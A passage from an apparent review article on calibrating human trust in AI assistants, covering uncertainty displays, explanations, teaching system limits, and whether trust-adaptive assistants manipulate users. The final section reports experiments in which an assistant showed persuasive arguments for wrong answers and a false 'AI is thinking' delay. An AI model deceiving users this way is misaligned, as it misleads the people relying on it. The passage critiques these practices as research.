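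In *Adjust for Trust*, people with high trust still over-relied on the assistant even though everyone, including the control groups, saw its confidence on every problem. In the experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, the displayed confidence varied too little to be of much use.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed uncertainty information works better. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

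Shading individual words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each reasoning step also checked less outside the chatbot, such as by searching the web. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Shading may have this effect because people assume the unshaded words have been verified. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compares ways to improve reliance on language models, notes that users need to know what such highlighting measures. It reflects how likely the model was to choose a word, not whether the statement is true, and a model can assign high probability to every word of a false sentence.

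Explanations carry a similar risk. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied on the AI more, without judging what the explanation said. The article recommends making users check the AI's recommendations, for example by asking them why one might be wrong. The 10-second pause in *Adjust for Trust* is a mild version of this, and its success suggests that some over-reliance comes from haste.

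### Explaining limits and practising with failures

People can also learn about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Some first saw examples of confident or unconfident assessments. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's assessment a lot.

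Only this information about limits reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance, but the cases people happened to see explained much more of the variation than what they had learned beforehand. Their ratings did not become better calibrated as they saw more cases, though they apparently never learned which assessments were right.

Two driving-simulator experiments give a rough idea of whether having seen a failure before is enough, or people also need to know its cause. In both, an automated car malfunctioned for some drivers and stopped safely at the roadside. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 several times during the trip.

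In the first experiment, all 31 drivers had experienced such a stop during practice, but without an explanation. In the second, about half of the 47 drivers had practised a stop and learned that large reflective surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. The others had done neither. The table shows the drivers whose cars malfunctioned.

| Preparation | Trust before the malfunction | Trust just after | Fall |
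|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without an explanation | 5.69 | 5.06 | 0.63 |
| Neither | 5.60 | 5.13 | 0.47 |
| Practice and an explanation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 0.08 |

Practice alone does not seem to have protected trust, so the explanation probably mattered. It gave drivers an outside cause for the error. Such an explanation may also help luggage screeners judge when an aid will fail. Hearing about the malfunction in advance did not significantly lower drivers' initial trust, which should reassure manufacturers who worry about admitting faults.

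However, the groups were small, with only 11 and 12 drivers in the last two rows. The researchers found a significant temporary fall in trust in one of these groups but not the other, and they did not test whether the falls differed. The experiments also measured only trust. If drivers stay calm after a malfunction because they know its cause, their trust may be well calibrated, or they may have stopped taking malfunctions seriously. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a simulator study by Khastgir and colleagues that offers better evidence on behaviour. In that study, drivers who knew a limited vehicle's capabilities and weaknesses had fewer accidents.

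A manufacturer can tell every driver about a system's limits in advance, without estimating how much each driver trusts it. This suits systems whose failures have causes that people can recognise, such as reflective trucks. A general chatbot can fail in so many ways that a useful list of its limits would be hard to write and even harder to remember. Adapting what the chatbot shows during use makes more sense, if its makers can find a good enough signal of the user's trust.

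### Is adapting to trust a form of manipulation?

An assistant that chooses its arguments to suit a person's state of mind could easily take advantage of that person. A company that wants people to accept more of its product's answers could reassure everyone who has doubts, including those who are right to doubt.

Some details of the experiments support this objection. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write convincing explanations for every option, even those it would not have selected. If a layperson's errors are unrelated to those of the 71% accurate assistant, the assistant is wrong in about 45% of their disagreements. In those cases, a person with low trust would see a persuasive case for a wrong answer. The "AI is thinking" message was false because no additional reasoning took place.

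The researchers reply that they aim to help people notice when trust is interfering with their judgement. They recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust, and they say nobody should use these methods to misrepresent what an AI believes. That standard would rule out the false message even if it had worked.

Fixed displays also influence people. The constant explanations made doctors less accurate, even though nobody had adapted them to the doctors' state of mind. Wischnewski and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between trust that reflects a system's capabilities and trust that comes from features unrelated to its reliability, such as a human-like appearance. A true reason to doubt an answer helps people judge it, while a fake delay only makes the assistant seem more thorough.

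The experiment with LLaMA suggests that an assistant can adapt to trust without inventing arguments. The model worked through each question ten times and gave its most frequent answer. It took its supporting explanation from an attempt that had reached that answer, and its counter-explanation from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If no attempt had reached the other answer, it showed no counter-explanation. People at extreme levels of trust still made better decisions. The experiments did not test whether this would hold if people knew that the assistant was choosing which reasoning to show them based on how much they trusted it.
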